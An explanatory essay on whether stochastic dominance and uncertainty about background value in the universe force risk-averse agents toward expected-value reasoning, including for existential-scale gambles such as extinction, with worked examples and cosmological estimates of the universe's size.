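# Whether choices about human extinction or AI takeover are small gambles beside the value of the rest of the universe

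## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theorists, who study how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, have long disputed whether a person may prefer a safe option to a risky one that is better on average. Since 2018 philosophers and economists have found that the answer depends partly on things the person cannot influence. If she cares about how much good and bad the whole universe contains, and is very unsure how much of it lies beyond the effects of her choice, then in most small gambles she must take the option that is better on average, however much she dislikes risk. It is harder to say whether this holds for choices about human extinction, or about who or what controls humanity's future, because those gambles may not be small.

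A hypothetical civilization has two options. It can stay on its home planet, which guarantees exactly 100 billion more happy lives, or it can attempt a far more ambitious future, with a 10 percent chance of 1,500 billion happy lives and a 90 percent chance of extinction. The example sets aside the rights of the people at risk and counts only future lives. On average, the gamble yields 150 billion lives, 50 percent more than the safe option. The person with the deciding vote cares about the whole universe, but she prefers the certainty of a decent future to a 10 percent chance of a splendid one. May she refuse the gamble?

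### Expected value and risk aversion

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The gamble's expected value is 0.1 × 1,500 + 0.9 × 0 = 150 billion lives. *Risk aversion* is a preference for a safer option over a riskier one of equal or somewhat higher expected value. The usual unit of value in this literature is the *life equivalent* (LE), the value of saving one typical happy human life. For simplicity, each future life in the example counts as one LE.

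Orthodox decision theory allows this kind of risk aversion. It requires maximizing expected *utility*, which need not be proportional to value. Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* that even someone who ranks outcomes purely by total welfare could use any increasing function of that total as her utility. Suppose the voter uses the square root, and nothing else of value exists. With lives counted in billions, the safe course has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 3.9, so she is consistent in refusing the gamble.

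One traditional reply is that, over a long enough series of independent gambles, a policy of maximizing expected value will almost certainly beat any given rival. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, objects that the proof of this needs an infinite series, which no actual person faces. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, agrees that the usual arguments do not favor expected value over risk-averse rivals, but argues that all but the most risk-averse people, looking at the larger series to which a decision belongs, would want the option with the highest expected value chosen every time. Reasoning about series fits extinction poorly, because a gamble that is far larger than all the others does not average out, and a civilization that loses it has no later gambles in which to recover.

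### Stochastic dominance

The newer argument starts from a much weaker principle. One option *stochastically dominates* another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it gives a higher chance. Tarsney's example uses a fair coin and two tickets. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. The Heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads, but the Tails ticket still stochastically dominates it, because both give a 50 percent chance of at least $1 and only the Tails ticket gives any chance of $2.

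Almost every theory of rational choice rules out choosing a dominated option. Part of the reason is that it should not matter which side of the coin pays. If the Tails ticket paid its $2 on heads instead, its holder would have exactly the same chances as before, and the ticket would now beat the Heads ticket on heads and tie with it on tails. Anyone who rejects options that are never better and sometimes worse, and who cares only about the payoffs and their probabilities, must therefore reject the Heads ticket in the original choice as well. Tarsney also argues, less formally, that the dominating option is at least as likely to deliver a result at least as good as any that someone cites in favor of the dominated one.

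Orthodox theorists and their main critics also agree on the ban. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory includes it, even though the theory allows a further kind of risk aversion that the orthodox axioms exclude. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose, at first allowed violations of the ban, and Tarsney reports that cumulative prospect theory replaced it largely for that reason. The few philosophers who dissent have special cases in mind, such as gambles with no finite expected value and outcomes that cannot be ranked against each other.

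Dominance matters for risk aversion because one option dominates another exactly when every expected-utility maximizer who prefers more value to less would choose it, whatever the shape of her utility function. Taken alone, the civilization's gamble neither dominates the safe course nor is dominated by it. The safe course guarantees at least 100 billion lives, which the gamble has only a 10 percent chance of reaching, but only the gamble offers a chance of 1,500 billion. The voter can therefore choose either without violating the ban on dominated options.

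### Value that the choice cannot change

*Background value* is all the value in the universe that the present choice does not affect, such as the lives of past people and animals, or of any beings in galaxies too distant to reach. The *stake* of a choice, written V, is the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes it could bring about. In the civilization's case, V is 1,500 billion LE. The total value of the universe is the background value plus whatever the choice adds. The argument also requires the background value to be probabilistically independent of the choice and its results, so that neither provides any information about the rest of the universe.

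Tarsney uses a story to show that the background can matter to the decision, even though it is the same whatever the voter does. Methuselah is the only sentient being who has ever existed or ever will, and he faces the only choice of his life. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10 percent chance of 1,500 happy years and a 90 percent chance of none. Tarsney thinks that Methuselah may choose either, and it is hard to see how he could talk Methuselah out of the safe option.

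Suppose a box now generates a random number after Methuselah chooses, and he receives that many extra years, happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative. Happy and unhappy years cancel, so he lives through only the balance. The number comes from a *Laplace distribution*, a two-sided exponential distribution whose probability density is highest at the center and falls by a constant proportion with each equal step away from it. Its *scale*, b, sets how fast the density falls. Here the center is zero and b is 10,000 years. His chances of reaching various totals are as follows, with unhappy years written as negative.

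| Total of at least | 100 years for certain | 10% chance of 1,500 years |
|---|---|---|
| −10,000 years | 81.79% | 81.86% |
| 0 years | 50.50% | 50.70% |
| 100 years | 50.00% | 50.21% |
| 1,500 years | 43.47% | 43.73% |
| 10,000 years | 18.58% | 18.69% |

The risky option comes out ahead by a tiny margin in every row, and at every total between and beyond those listed. Before the box arrived, Methuselah could defend the safe option by saying that it guaranteed him 100 years. It no longer guarantees him anything, and the risky option now gives him a better chance of reaching 100 years.

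The box spreads his prospects so thinly that no stretch of 1,500 years is much more likely than its neighbors. Each year that his choice adds, wherever it falls, therefore raises his chance of passing any given mark by nearly the same small amount. The risky option adds 150 years on average and the safe one adds 100, so the risky option gives him a better chance of passing every mark.

Tarsney then replaces Methuselah with Alice, a utilitarian choosing between the same two quantities of happy life for other people. Her uncertainty about the rest of the universe has the same shape as his uncertainty about the box. If she counts everyone's welfare equally, it makes no difference to her that the extra years belong to distant strangers. Her decision therefore has the same structure as his, and she too should take the risk.

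In the discussion under *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance*, an online explanation of Tarsney's paper, one commenter objects to this step, saying that what a person may do should not depend on parts of the universe that her actions don't affect. On Tarsney's account, it could depend on her beliefs about the welfare of the ancient Egyptians. This is a real problem for the account, though the commenter is willing to accept it. Only her uncertainty about the Egyptians matters, however, not how well they lived, because adding a known amount to the background shifts both options equally and leaves every dominance relation unchanged. The argument also doesn't apply to a person who cares about the difference she makes and not about the total that results, since she has no reason to count the Egyptians' welfare.

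### The near-expected-value result

Methuselah's case is an instance of a general theorem, the *near-expected-value result*. Enough background uncertainty makes the option with higher expected value stochastically dominant in most cases. As long as the expected values are finite, no amount of background uncertainty can make the option with lower expected value dominant. With enough background uncertainty, someone whose only rule is never to choose a dominated option must therefore choose almost as if she were maximizing expected value, whatever her attitude to risk.

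"Enough" refers to two properties of the background. The first is its *spread*, how widely a person's probabilities for its value are dispersed. The standard measure is the *interquartile range* (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For a Laplace distribution it is about 1.39b, so the IQR of Methuselah's box is about 13,900 years, roughly nine times his stake. The second is the weight of its *tails*, the parts of the distribution far from the center. A tail is heavy if probability falls off slowly there.

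A small example from the online explanation shows why tails matter. A safe option makes one person happier for certain, and a risky one has a 10 percent chance of making 20 people happier. Someone then subtracts a whole number from the total, picked at random from 1 to 19. The risky option now gives a 10 percent chance of a total above zero, and the safe option gives none. At lower totals the safe option does better. The chance of a total above −11 is 57.9 percent with the safe option and 57.4 percent with the risky one, and the worst possible total is −18 with the safe option and −19 with the risky one. An option with a worse worst case can never dominate, so the same problem arises with any background that has a fixed minimum. A bell curve has no minimum, but its tails still thin out too fast for the risky option to dominate, while a Laplace distribution has tails just heavy enough.

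Economists reached the theorem at about the same time as Tarsney. Tarsney's curriculum vitae (2025) lists talks in York and Lyon in June 2018 on whether stochastic dominance can constrain attitudes to risk. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, by the economists Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), first appeared a month later and was published in a journal in 2020. Each side describes the other's work as independent, and Tarsney says the very large earlier literature on stochastic dominance seems to have missed the phenomenon.

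Pomatto and his colleagues proved that whenever one gamble has a higher expected value than another, *some* independent background uncertainty makes it dominant. They had everyday finance in mind. For a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10, they constructed a background with a standard deviation of about $3,525 that makes accepting the toss dominate declining it, and they compare risks of that size to unemployment or changes in house prices. Tarsney started instead with the shape of a person's actual uncertainty and asked how spread out it would have to be for one option to dominate. He also found that when an option's advantage rests on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff, dominance requires much more background uncertainty, so the result covers most cases but not all.

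Work on the theorem has continued. Tarsney's curriculum vitae lists another paper on moral decisions under background uncertainty as forthcoming in *Noûs*. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) extends the economists' theorem to weaker forms of dominance, which apply when two gambles have the same expected value and differ only in features such as variance.

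### Why existential-scale choices are the hard case

The argument so far depends on the stake being small compared with the spread. Suppose Methuselah's box had a scale of 1,000 years instead of 10,000. Its spread would be about 1,390 years, a little less than his stake of 1,500. His chance of ending with a total of zero or better would be 54.8 percent with the safe option and 53.9 percent with the risky one, so the risky option would no longer dominate and Methuselah may again choose the safe option.

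The opening example has the same numbers, with billions of lives in place of years. If the voter's uncertainty about background value follows a Laplace distribution with a spread of about 14,000 billion LE, the gamble dominates and she is not permitted to refuse it. She can permissibly refuse it if the spread is a tenth of that.

For everyday moral choices the condition is easy to meet. Tarsney argues that a reasonable person's spread for the value of the universe must be at least on the order of a billion LE, and perhaps far more, while few decisions affect more than a handful of lives. An *existential-scale choice* is one that could decide whether a civilization has a long future, or who controls it. Decisions that bear on engineered pandemics, nuclear war or whether AI systems take control from humans can be of this kind. They may put at stake everything a civilization could achieve in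 its *reachable region*, the part of the universe that a civilization starting now could ever affect. Tarsney quotes an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a future civilization originating on Earth might support the equivalent of 10<sup>52</sup> human lives. A spread of a billion LE is tiny by comparison, so a risk-averse person is required to gamble with such a future only if her uncertainty about the background is also astronomically large.

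There are three positions on whether humanity's entire future is a small stake. Some hold that it is, because the universe beyond the reachable region may be so vast, and its value so uncertain. Opponents reply that a future on Bostrom's scale could match or exceed any spread of uncertainty about that value that a reasonable person should have, so risk-averse people may still refuse the gamble. Others hold that the size of the future often does not matter, because many real choices trade a modest, fairly certain good for a slightly better chance of a long future. In those choices, it is mainly the modest good that has to be small compared with the spread.

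## How small a gamble has to be

A stake is small, as Methuselah's was, when a person's probabilities for background value hardly change across a range of values as wide as the stake. But these probabilities always change a little, and the amount of change determines how much better on average a risky option must be before she has to take it.

### How uncertainty straightens a utility function

Take someone who maximizes expected utility, and whose utility u depends only on the total value of the universe and rises with it. Call the background value B and its probability density β. Her own choice adds a local payoff, x. Since she doesn't know B, the utility of x to her is an average over everything that B might be:

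v(x) = E[u(B + x)]

Here E is the expected value. Her choices among local payoffs depend only on v. If v is a straight line, she is risk-neutral, and v can be nearly straight even where u bends sharply.

The simplest case is a person who cares only whether the total value reaches some threshold t. Her utility is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Without background uncertainty, she could have extreme attitudes to risk, because a payoff matters to her only if it raises the total to at least t. With background uncertainty, her expected utility from a payoff x, v(x), is the probability that B is at least t − x. The slope of v at x is therefore β(t − x), the density of background value at the point where a payoff of x is just enough to reach t. Across the whole stake, the slope changes only as much as this density changes over an interval of length V.

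Suppose the density β changes at a proportional rate of at most r, meaning |β′|/β ≤ r. Then β changes by a factor of at most e<sup>rV</sup> over a distance V, so the slope of v also varies by at most that factor across the stake.

The same bound holds for every other increasing utility function u, as long as expected utilities are finite. Each such u is a weighted mix of these all-or-nothing functions, with the most weight on the marks where u climbs fastest. The slope of v is the same weighted mix of densities, and if no density in the mix changes by more than a factor of e<sup>rV</sup>, neither does the mix.

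Suppose someone gives each unit of total value below zero ten times the weight of each unit above it, and her choice can change the total by anything from −V/2 to V/2. If she knew that background value was exactly zero, a loss would matter ten times as much to her as an equal gain. If her uncertainty about background value instead follows a Laplace distribution centered on zero with scale b = 10V, the slope of v falls only from about 5.72 to about 5.28 across the stake, a factor of 1.08. For a Laplace distribution r is 1/b, so the general bound on this factor is e<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.11. She still gives totals below zero the same extra weight, but her choice now has little effect on whether the total is above or below zero.

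### Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem

Tarsney states his result in terms of dominance. He compares two options, O and P, by subtracting P's chance of reaching each level of payoff from O's. The sum of these differences over the levels where O's chance is higher is what he calls the expectational upside of choosing O. The size of their sum over the levels where P's chance is higher is the expectational downside. The upside minus the downside equals the difference in expected value.

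Under the Sufficiency Theorem, O stochastically dominates P if the ratio of upside to downside exceeds the largest factor by which the background density changes over any distance up to the range of possible payoffs. That range is in general the stake V, so if the background has a maximum rate r, the factor is at most e<sup>rV</sup>.

This works because the slope of v is bounded. An expected-utility maximizer who switches from P to O gains at least the upside times the lowest slope of v and loses at most the downside times the highest slope. Her gain therefore exceeds her loss if the ratio of upside to downside is greater than the ratio of the highest slope to the lowest. This holds for every utility function that satisfies the bound, so O dominates P.

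We can apply the theorem to the civilization in the opening example, which can have 100 billion happy lives for certain or a 10 percent chance of 1,500 billion. The safe option is 90 percentage points more likely to reach any level up to 100 billion, so the downside of the gamble is 0.9 × 100 = 90. The gamble is 10 points more likely to reach any level from there up to 1,500 billion, so its upside is 0.1 × 1,400 = 140. The ratio of upside to downside is about 1.56. If background value follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000 billion LE, its density changes by a factor of at most e<sup>0.15</sup>, or 1.16, over the stake. This is less than 1.56, so the gamble dominates. With a scale of 1,000 billion LE the factor is about 4.5, and the theorem does not settle whether the gamble dominates.

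Tarsney says a background has *large tails* when its proportional rate of change has a finite upper limit. Stretching such a distribution to s times its width divides the rate by s, so enough stretching brings the factor as close to 1 as one likes, and the near-expected-value result follows. A brief violation of the condition, such as a sharp spike in the density, does not always weaken the result much, so Tarsney treats the condition as a very good approximate test of where dominance can constrain attitudes to risk.

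When the background's IQR is ten times the range of payoffs, he puts the factor at about 1.15 for a Laplace distribution and about 1.22 for a *Cauchy distribution*, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no expected value. Dominance comparisons still make sense with a Cauchy background because they involve only the chances of reaching each level. The same definitions give the factors for other stakes.

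| Stake as a multiple of the IQR | Factor, Laplace | Factor, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 10 | about 1,000,000 | about 400 |

For small stakes the Cauchy distribution does slightly worse than the Laplace, despite its heavier tails, because its density falls fastest in proportional terms on the shoulders of the curve, just outside the central peak. Over long distances the Cauchy does better, because far from the center its density falls only with the square of the distance, whereas a Laplace density keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each step. The shape of the tails therefore matters far more when the stake is larger than the spread than it does in everyday choices.

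Tarsney uses a choice about a few lives to show how strong the constraint can be. In his Basic Gamble, a coin toss either saves two lives or causes one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. The upside is 1 and the downside is 0.5, so tossing the coin dominates if the density never changes by more than a factor of two over any stretch of 3 LE. In a closer version of the choice, acting still causes a death with probability 0.5, but it saves the two lives with a probability p that can be lower than 0.5, and otherwise nothing happens. Acting has the higher expected value whenever p is above 0.25.

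Tarsney models the background value with a Laplace distribution whose scale is about 167 LE, so the agent is 95 percent sure of the value of the rest of the universe to within 500 lives either way. He thinks this is far too confident for a real person, and chose it to make dominance hard to achieve. Even so, acting dominates once p exceeds about 0.25226. Refusing to act at p = 0.253 is therefore a dominated choice, even though acting kills someone half the time and on average saves barely more lives than it takes. The example leaves out any moral rule against causing deaths.

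### The exact condition

The Sufficiency Theorem requires more background uncertainty than necessary, because it compares the steepest and the flattest slopes that v could have anywhere in the stake. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition that cannot be improved for choices between accepting and declining a gamble. This condition compares one number for the background with one for the gamble.

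They measure the background by its *exponential size*, S, which is the reciprocal of the fastest proportional rate at which the probability density rises as totals go from worse to better. When S is large, the density never rises quickly. For a Laplace distribution, S is the scale b.

They measure the gamble by its *riskiness*, R, an index that the economists Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano proposed in 2008. A person with the utility function −e<sup>−αx</sup>, where a larger α means greater aversion to risk, has the same attitude to a given gamble however much they already have. At some value of α, such a person is indifferent between accepting and declining the gamble, and R is 1/α for that value. Equivalently, R is the positive number that solves E[e<sup>−X/R</sup>] = 1, where X is the gamble's payoff. A gamble has a high R if only people with little aversion to risk would accept it.

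Mu and colleagues' theorem is that accepting a gamble with positive expected value dominates declining it whenever R ≤ S.

Their proof reduces a question about dominance to one about a single imaginary person. Accepting the gamble dominates refusing it if, for every number a, accepting does not raise the chance that the total value is at or below a. Let G(a) be the chance that the background value alone is at or below a, and let X be the gamble's payoff. With the gamble added, the chance that the total is at or below a is the average of G(a − X) over the possible payoffs, so that average must never exceed G(a).

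Suppose someone has no background uncertainty and has the utility function −G(−x). G meets the requirement exactly when she would accept the gamble whatever she already has. Her risk aversion at x equals the proportional rate at which the background density rises at −x, which never exceeds 1/S. She is therefore nowhere more risk-averse than a person with the utility function −e<sup>−x/S</sup>. That person accepts every gamble whose riskiness is S or less, so she does too.

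The condition is the best possible in the sense that a background makes it dominant to accept *every* favorable gamble with riskiness up to some level if and only if the background's size is at least that level. Accepting a particular gamble may still be dominant under a background that fails the condition, since the background's density might rise quickly only over a short stretch. With a Laplace background, though, the condition is exact for each gamble, because the density rises at its maximum rate all the way up to the center.

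The condition reproduces Tarsney's threshold of 0.25226 for his close choice about two lives, whereas the Sufficiency Theorem alone guarantees dominance only above about 0.2545. The difference is larger for the civilization. Relative to the safe option, its gamble has a 90 percent chance of losing 100 billion lives and a 10 percent chance of gaining 1,400 billion. The gamble's riskiness is about 1,580 billion, so it dominates when the Laplace scale is at least 1,580 billion LE, or a spread of about 2,190 billion. The Sufficiency Theorem requires a scale more than twice as large.

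So in this case the spread in the background value need be only about one and a half times the stake, because the civilization's gamble is 50 percent better than the safe option on average. If the gamble were only 1 percent better, the same stake would require a much wider spread. How small the stake must be relative to the spread therefore depends on how much better the gamble is on average.

The economists were interested in gambles over money. A gamble that wins $11 or loses $10 with equal probability has a riskiness of about $110. A person must accept it if the uncertainty in her wealth follows a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of about $156 or more. (The standard deviation of a Laplace distribution is about 1.41 times its scale parameter b, almost the same as its IQR.) For a gamble that wins $550 or loses $500, the required standard deviation is $7,785. According to Mu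 and colleagues, someone who holds $100,000 in a stock index fund faces a standard deviation of around $15,000 over a year. Yet they cite a survey in which 71 percent of a US bank's clients, with median wealth above $10 million, turned the larger gamble down.

They conclude that people who behave this way either violate dominance or consider each gamble without the other risks they face. The survey is evidence about how people choose, so it does not count against a claim about how they ought to choose. But it suggests that few people's intuitions about risk take those other risks into account. The same may be true of intuitions about refusing a gamble with humanity's future.

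### Half the best future for certain

Suppose the best future open to a civilization is worth V. The civilization can secure half of that value for certain, or it can take a gamble that yields all of it with probability p and otherwise nothing. The gamble is better on average if p is above 0.5. The calculation below shows how far above 0.5 p must be before a risk-averse person has to take the gamble. It is not taken from Tarsney or from Mu and colleagues, but it uses only the slope bound.

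If she gambles, she has a probability p of gaining the upper half of the future, which is worth v(V) − v(V/2) to her. She has a probability 1 − p of losing the lower half, which is worth v(V/2) − v(0). Every point in the lower half has a partner in the upper half exactly V/2 above it, and the slope of v at the lower point is at most e<sup>rV/2</sup> times the slope at its partner. The lower half is therefore worth at most e<sup>rV/2</sup> times as much to her as the upper half. She does at least as well by gambling whenever

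p / (1 − p) ≥ e<sup>rV/2</sup>

With a Laplace background, r is 1/b, and rearranging gives

p ≥ 1 / (1 + e<sup>−V/2b</sup>)

The condition R ≤ S gives the same threshold, which confirms that with a Laplace background the gamble does not dominate at any lower probability. By the same argument in reverse, if p is at most 1 / (1 + e<sup>V/2b</sup>), the certain half dominates the gamble, and even a risk-loving person has to take the certain half.

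| V/b | Spread as a multiple of V | Certain half dominates up to p of about | Gamble dominates from p of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 139 | 0.499 | 0.501 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 0.488 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

Neither option dominates between the last two columns. When p lies between 0.5 and the threshold for the gamble, a risk-averse person may refuse but doesn't have to. A person who maximizes expected value will gamble throughout that range, and the dominance argument doesn't count against her either.

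When the spread is about 14 times the stake, a risk-averse person must accept the gamble once it is 2.5 percent better on average than the certain half. When the spread is 1.39 times the stake, it has to be about 24 percent better. For small stakes, the threshold probability exceeds one half by about V/8b, so halving the stake halves the room she has to refuse. The constraint weakens gradually as the stake grows, until it rules out almost nothing. If the stake is ten times the scale, she may turn down a 99 percent chance of the best possible future to be sure of half of it.

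If the stake is a hundred times the scale, the gamble dominates only if the chance of ending with nothing is below about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup>. This threshold is so low largely because the Laplace distribution has thin tails. With a Cauchy background of the same spread, the slope bound guarantees dominance once p reaches about 0.9998. That is still a very high probability, so a person remains almost entirely free to refuse ordinary gambles with the future.

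### Why spread is not enough without heavy tails

It might seem that any distribution would do if it were wide enough. People with the utility function −e<sup>−αt</sup>, where t is now the total value of the universe, show that this is false. Adding a background to a local payoff x gives

v(x) = E[−e<sup>−α(B + x)</sup>] = −e<sup>−αx</sup> × E[e<sup>−αB</sup>]

The last term does not depend on x. If it is finite, independent background uncertainty multiplies all of the person's utilities by the same positive number, so she ranks her options exactly as she would if nothing else existed.

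With a normal distribution (a bell curve), the last term is always finite. However wide the curve is, people with this kind of utility function and a large enough α refuse the gamble, so it cannot dominate. In terms of the slope bound, a normal density falls at a proportional rate that keeps growing with distance from the center, so r has no finite value.

With a Laplace distribution, the last term is finite only if α is less than 1/b. People below that limit are unaffected by the background, but their risk aversion is mild enough that they accept every gamble with R ≤ S anyway. Everyone at or above the limit has an expected utility of minus infinity whichever option they take. The people who would have refused the gamble therefore have no finite expected utilities to compare, which is why, as Mu and colleagues point out, their theorem does not contradict the fact about exponential utility.

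The theorem's result for the most cautious people is more than a technicality, because a similar result holds when their expected utilities are finite. Suppose such a person's utility follows the exponential curve down to some extremely bad total and is constant below it. Her expected utilities are then finite, and with a Laplace background that meets the condition, she always prefers the gamble, however low that total is. With a normal background, she would still refuse, provided that α is large enough and the curve continues far enough down.

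With a normal background, however, the gamble fails to dominate only because of extremely low totals. Suppose a person must choose between half a future for certain and a 60 percent chance of all of it, and background value has a standard deviation of 100 times the stake. If the background had a Laplace distribution of similar spread, the gamble would dominate once its probability of success reached about 0.501. If the background is normal, the 60 percent gamble raises her chance of reaching any given total down to about 81 standard deviations below the mean, and lowers it only for totals below that. The probability that background value is that low is less than 1 in 10<sup>1,400</sup>.

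A person with exponential utility who refuses this gamble must have an α above about 0.81/V. With that much aversion, nearly all of her expected utility comes from totals at least that far below the mean. She can refuse without violating dominance, but only by basing her choice on possibilities she considers almost infinitely improbable. One could reasonably say that nobody should choose on that basis, but that would be a further premise about rationality, and the dominance argument is appealing because it doesn't need one.

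Mu and colleagues face a similar problem when the background value has a fixed minimum. They find it implausible that anyone would turn down a very favorable small gamble merely because it could lower the worst possible total. They keep the strict definition of dominance and assume that background value has no minimum, but mention that one could instead restrict which attitudes to risk are permissible.

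Their calculations for particular attitudes to risk suggest that ordinary risk aversion does not depend on such remote possibilities. They computed how uncertain a person must be about her wealth to accept the $11 and $10 gamble, if she follows cumulative prospect theory with the parameter values that psychologists usually assume. A standard deviation of $62 is enough if the uncertainty has a Laplace distribution, and $44 is enough if it is normal, even though the normal distribution has thinner tails.

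The economists have another way to allow normal distributions, which is to put a floor under wealth. In most financial settings, bankruptcy keeps a person from losing more than she has. With a floor at zero and normally distributed wealth averaging $100,000, accepting the $11 and $10 gamble dominates rejecting it once the standard deviation reaches about $3,319. The floor removes the distant left tail. The total value of the universe has no obvious equivalent floor, since someone who cares about that total has no reason to be indifferent between a terrible universe and one that is far worse.

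Only the left tail, on the side of bad totals, matters when a person chooses between a certain payoff and a gamble that is better on average. In most real choices about the future, neither option is certain, so the right tail matters too. Compare a 60 percent chance of 300 billion happy lives with a 10 percent chance of 1,500 billion. The first gamble is better on average, at 180 billion against 150 billion, but a person who loves risk may prefer the second. To rule that out, the density must not fall too quickly on the side of good totals either. Mu and colleagues prove that if the density changes slowly enough in both directions, the option with the higher expected value dominates in any choice between two gambles with limited payoffs. How slowly it has to change depends on the gambles.

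## The case that humanity's whole future is a small stake

Estimates of how good humanity's future could be depend on physical facts such as how much energy stars release, how far a civilization can travel, and how many minds a given amount of matter can support. The same physics presumably holds beyond humanity's reach. If a civilization from Earth could support 10<sup>52</sup> lives, so could one that starts in a suitable place elsewhere. A higher or lower estimate of humanity's potential therefore changes both the stake and the spread of possible values for the rest of the universe. The ratio between them depends on how many futures like ours the rest of the universe might contain, and on how uncertain we should be about that number.

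Tarsney does not go this far. He assumes that the prize in a gamble on Bostrom's 10<sup>52</sup> lives is much larger than the spread. But he allows that the spread may be far above his floor of a billion LE, and his arguments about the background support most of the premises that the bolder conclusion needs.

### Why the tails should be heavy

A person whose background distribution lacks large tails must become more and more confident, without limit, about which of two neighboring totals is more likely as the totals get farther from the center. Tarsney gives the example of two totals near minus 19 trillion that differ by one unit. Nobody has evidence that makes one of them vastly more probable than the other, and it would be odd to discriminate even more sharply between totals that are farther out. Bell curves have this property, and although people often use them, they rarely have reason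 to trust the relative probabilities 80 standard deviations from the center.

He also argues from uncertainty about which distribution is right. Someone unsure among several should average them, weighted by their probabilities, and far enough out the heaviest tail makes up most of the average. A rough calculation suggests that even a tiny credence in heavy tails can matter. The previous section described a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 times the stake, under which a 60 percent chance of the best future failed to dominate half of it for certain. Suppose a person gives that bell curve all but one millionth of her credence, and gives the rest to a Laplace distribution whose scale equals the bell curve's standard deviation. Beyond about six standard deviations, the Laplace distribution contributes most of her probability density. Her density then never changes by more than about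 6 percent across an interval as wide as the stake, and the gamble dominates once its chance of success exceeds about 50.7 percent.

In the remaining argument, Tarsney models what people know about the size of the universe. If space is *closed*, it curves back on itself like a three-dimensional version of the surface of a sphere, and its volume is finite. Cosmologists describe the curvature with a parameter, Ω, which is negative for a closed universe, zero for a flat one and positive for an open one. In the simplest models, flat and open universes are infinite. The volume of a closed universe is proportional to |Ω|<sup>−3/2</sup>, so a nearly flat one is enormous.

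Before looking at detailed measurements, a person needs a starting probability distribution for Ω, called a *prior*. Tarsney uses the "astronomer's prior" from Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk's *How flat can you get?* (2009). For a closed universe, it makes every value of Ω between −1 and 0 equally likely. The range stops at −1 because a universe with stronger curvature would be too young to contain the oldest known objects.

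Dividing the curvature by four multiplies the volume by eight. Under this prior, the probability that the universe exceeds a given volume therefore falls only by a factor of four when that volume is multiplied by eight. The probability density is proportional to V<sup>−5/3</sup>, where V is the volume of the universe, not the stake. This tail is so heavy that the volume has no finite expected value. That is a problem for anyone who wants to maximize expected total value but, as with a Cauchy background, it does not prevent dominance. Measurements cannot remove the tail, because nobody can measure curvature more finely than about 10<sup>−4</sup>, and the largest closed universes all have curvatures below that limit.

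To infer the universe's value from its volume, Tarsney assumes that beings with welfare are not much sparser in larger universes, and that their average welfare could be positive or negative. The possibility of a negative average is essential because if a person were certain that life elsewhere is good overall, her background value would have a fixed minimum, which would keep the gamble from dominating. Such certainty would be hard to defend, given how little anyone knows about distant lives.

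### Where a large enough spread could come from

Some of Tarsney's evidence for a large spread comes from Earth. About 10<sup>11</sup> humans have lived so far. Present animal populations suggest that more than 10<sup>18</sup> mammals and 10<sup>21</sup> vertebrates have lived, but even the present populations are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Nobody knows whether these animals' lives were good on average, or whether insects have welfare at all. This background uncertainty is large compared with the stakes of a choice about a few lives, or a few million, but negligible compared with 10<sup>52</sup> lives.

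He also points to choices that other people will make. If many future choices resemble the present one and are independent of it, their combined outcome behaves like a random walk, and its spread grows with the square root of their number. If each choice is an even bet between nothing and a full stake, about 220 of them would produce a spread ten times the stake. These can't be humanity's own future choices, because humanity will make those only if it survives the present one. Such random walks have thin tails, as Tarsney notes, so they can widen a heavy-tailed distribution but cannot replace it.

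For an existential-scale choice, nearly all of the spread must therefore come from the rest of the universe. A person is unsure how large it is, how many planets have life, how many beings live on each, and how well their lives go. Astronomers can at least partly measure the size, but not the other quantities.

### How many reachable regions there are

The *observable universe* is the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach us. Its radius is now about 47 billion light-years. According to *Inflation and the Cosmic Microwave Background*, this radius will approach 62 billion light-years in the distant future, measured in today's distances. The difference, 15 billion light-years, is the farthest that light leaving here now can travel, so humanity can reach no farther. The observable universe has about 30 times the volume of a region with that radius.

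Tarsney cites a lower bound of 251 Hubble volumes for the whole universe, with 99 percent confidence, and converts this to about 7.7 times the observable universe. The conversion appears to be a mistake. Cosmologists use "Hubble volume" in two ways. *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) uses it for a sphere with a radius of about 4,000 megaparsecs, or 13 billion light-years. Tegmark's *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009) uses it for the entire observable universe, which has more than 30 times the volume.

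The bound comes from Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2011), in *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size*. They write of "Hubble spheres", but they define the number by the edge of the observable universe, so the bound is 251 *observable universes*, or about 7,500 reachable regions. Their estimate of the universe's radius of curvature, at least 42 gigaparsecs (about 137 billion light-years), confirms this reading. A closed universe with that radius would already contain more than 100 observable universes.

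The number depends partly on the prior. Vardanyan and colleagues averaged over several cosmological models, including flat ones, which raise the bound. With the astronomer's prior, the bound is 398 observable universes. Their 2009 paper, which used slightly older data, gave a limit of only about 5 that did not depend on the choice of prior.

Newer measurements make a small universe less likely. *It's All Ok* (Chen and Zaldarriaga, 2025) discusses galaxy distances mapped by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). Combined with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, these distances give a curvature parameter of Ωₖ = 0.0023 ± 0.0011. This slightly favors an open universe, at about two standard errors from flat.

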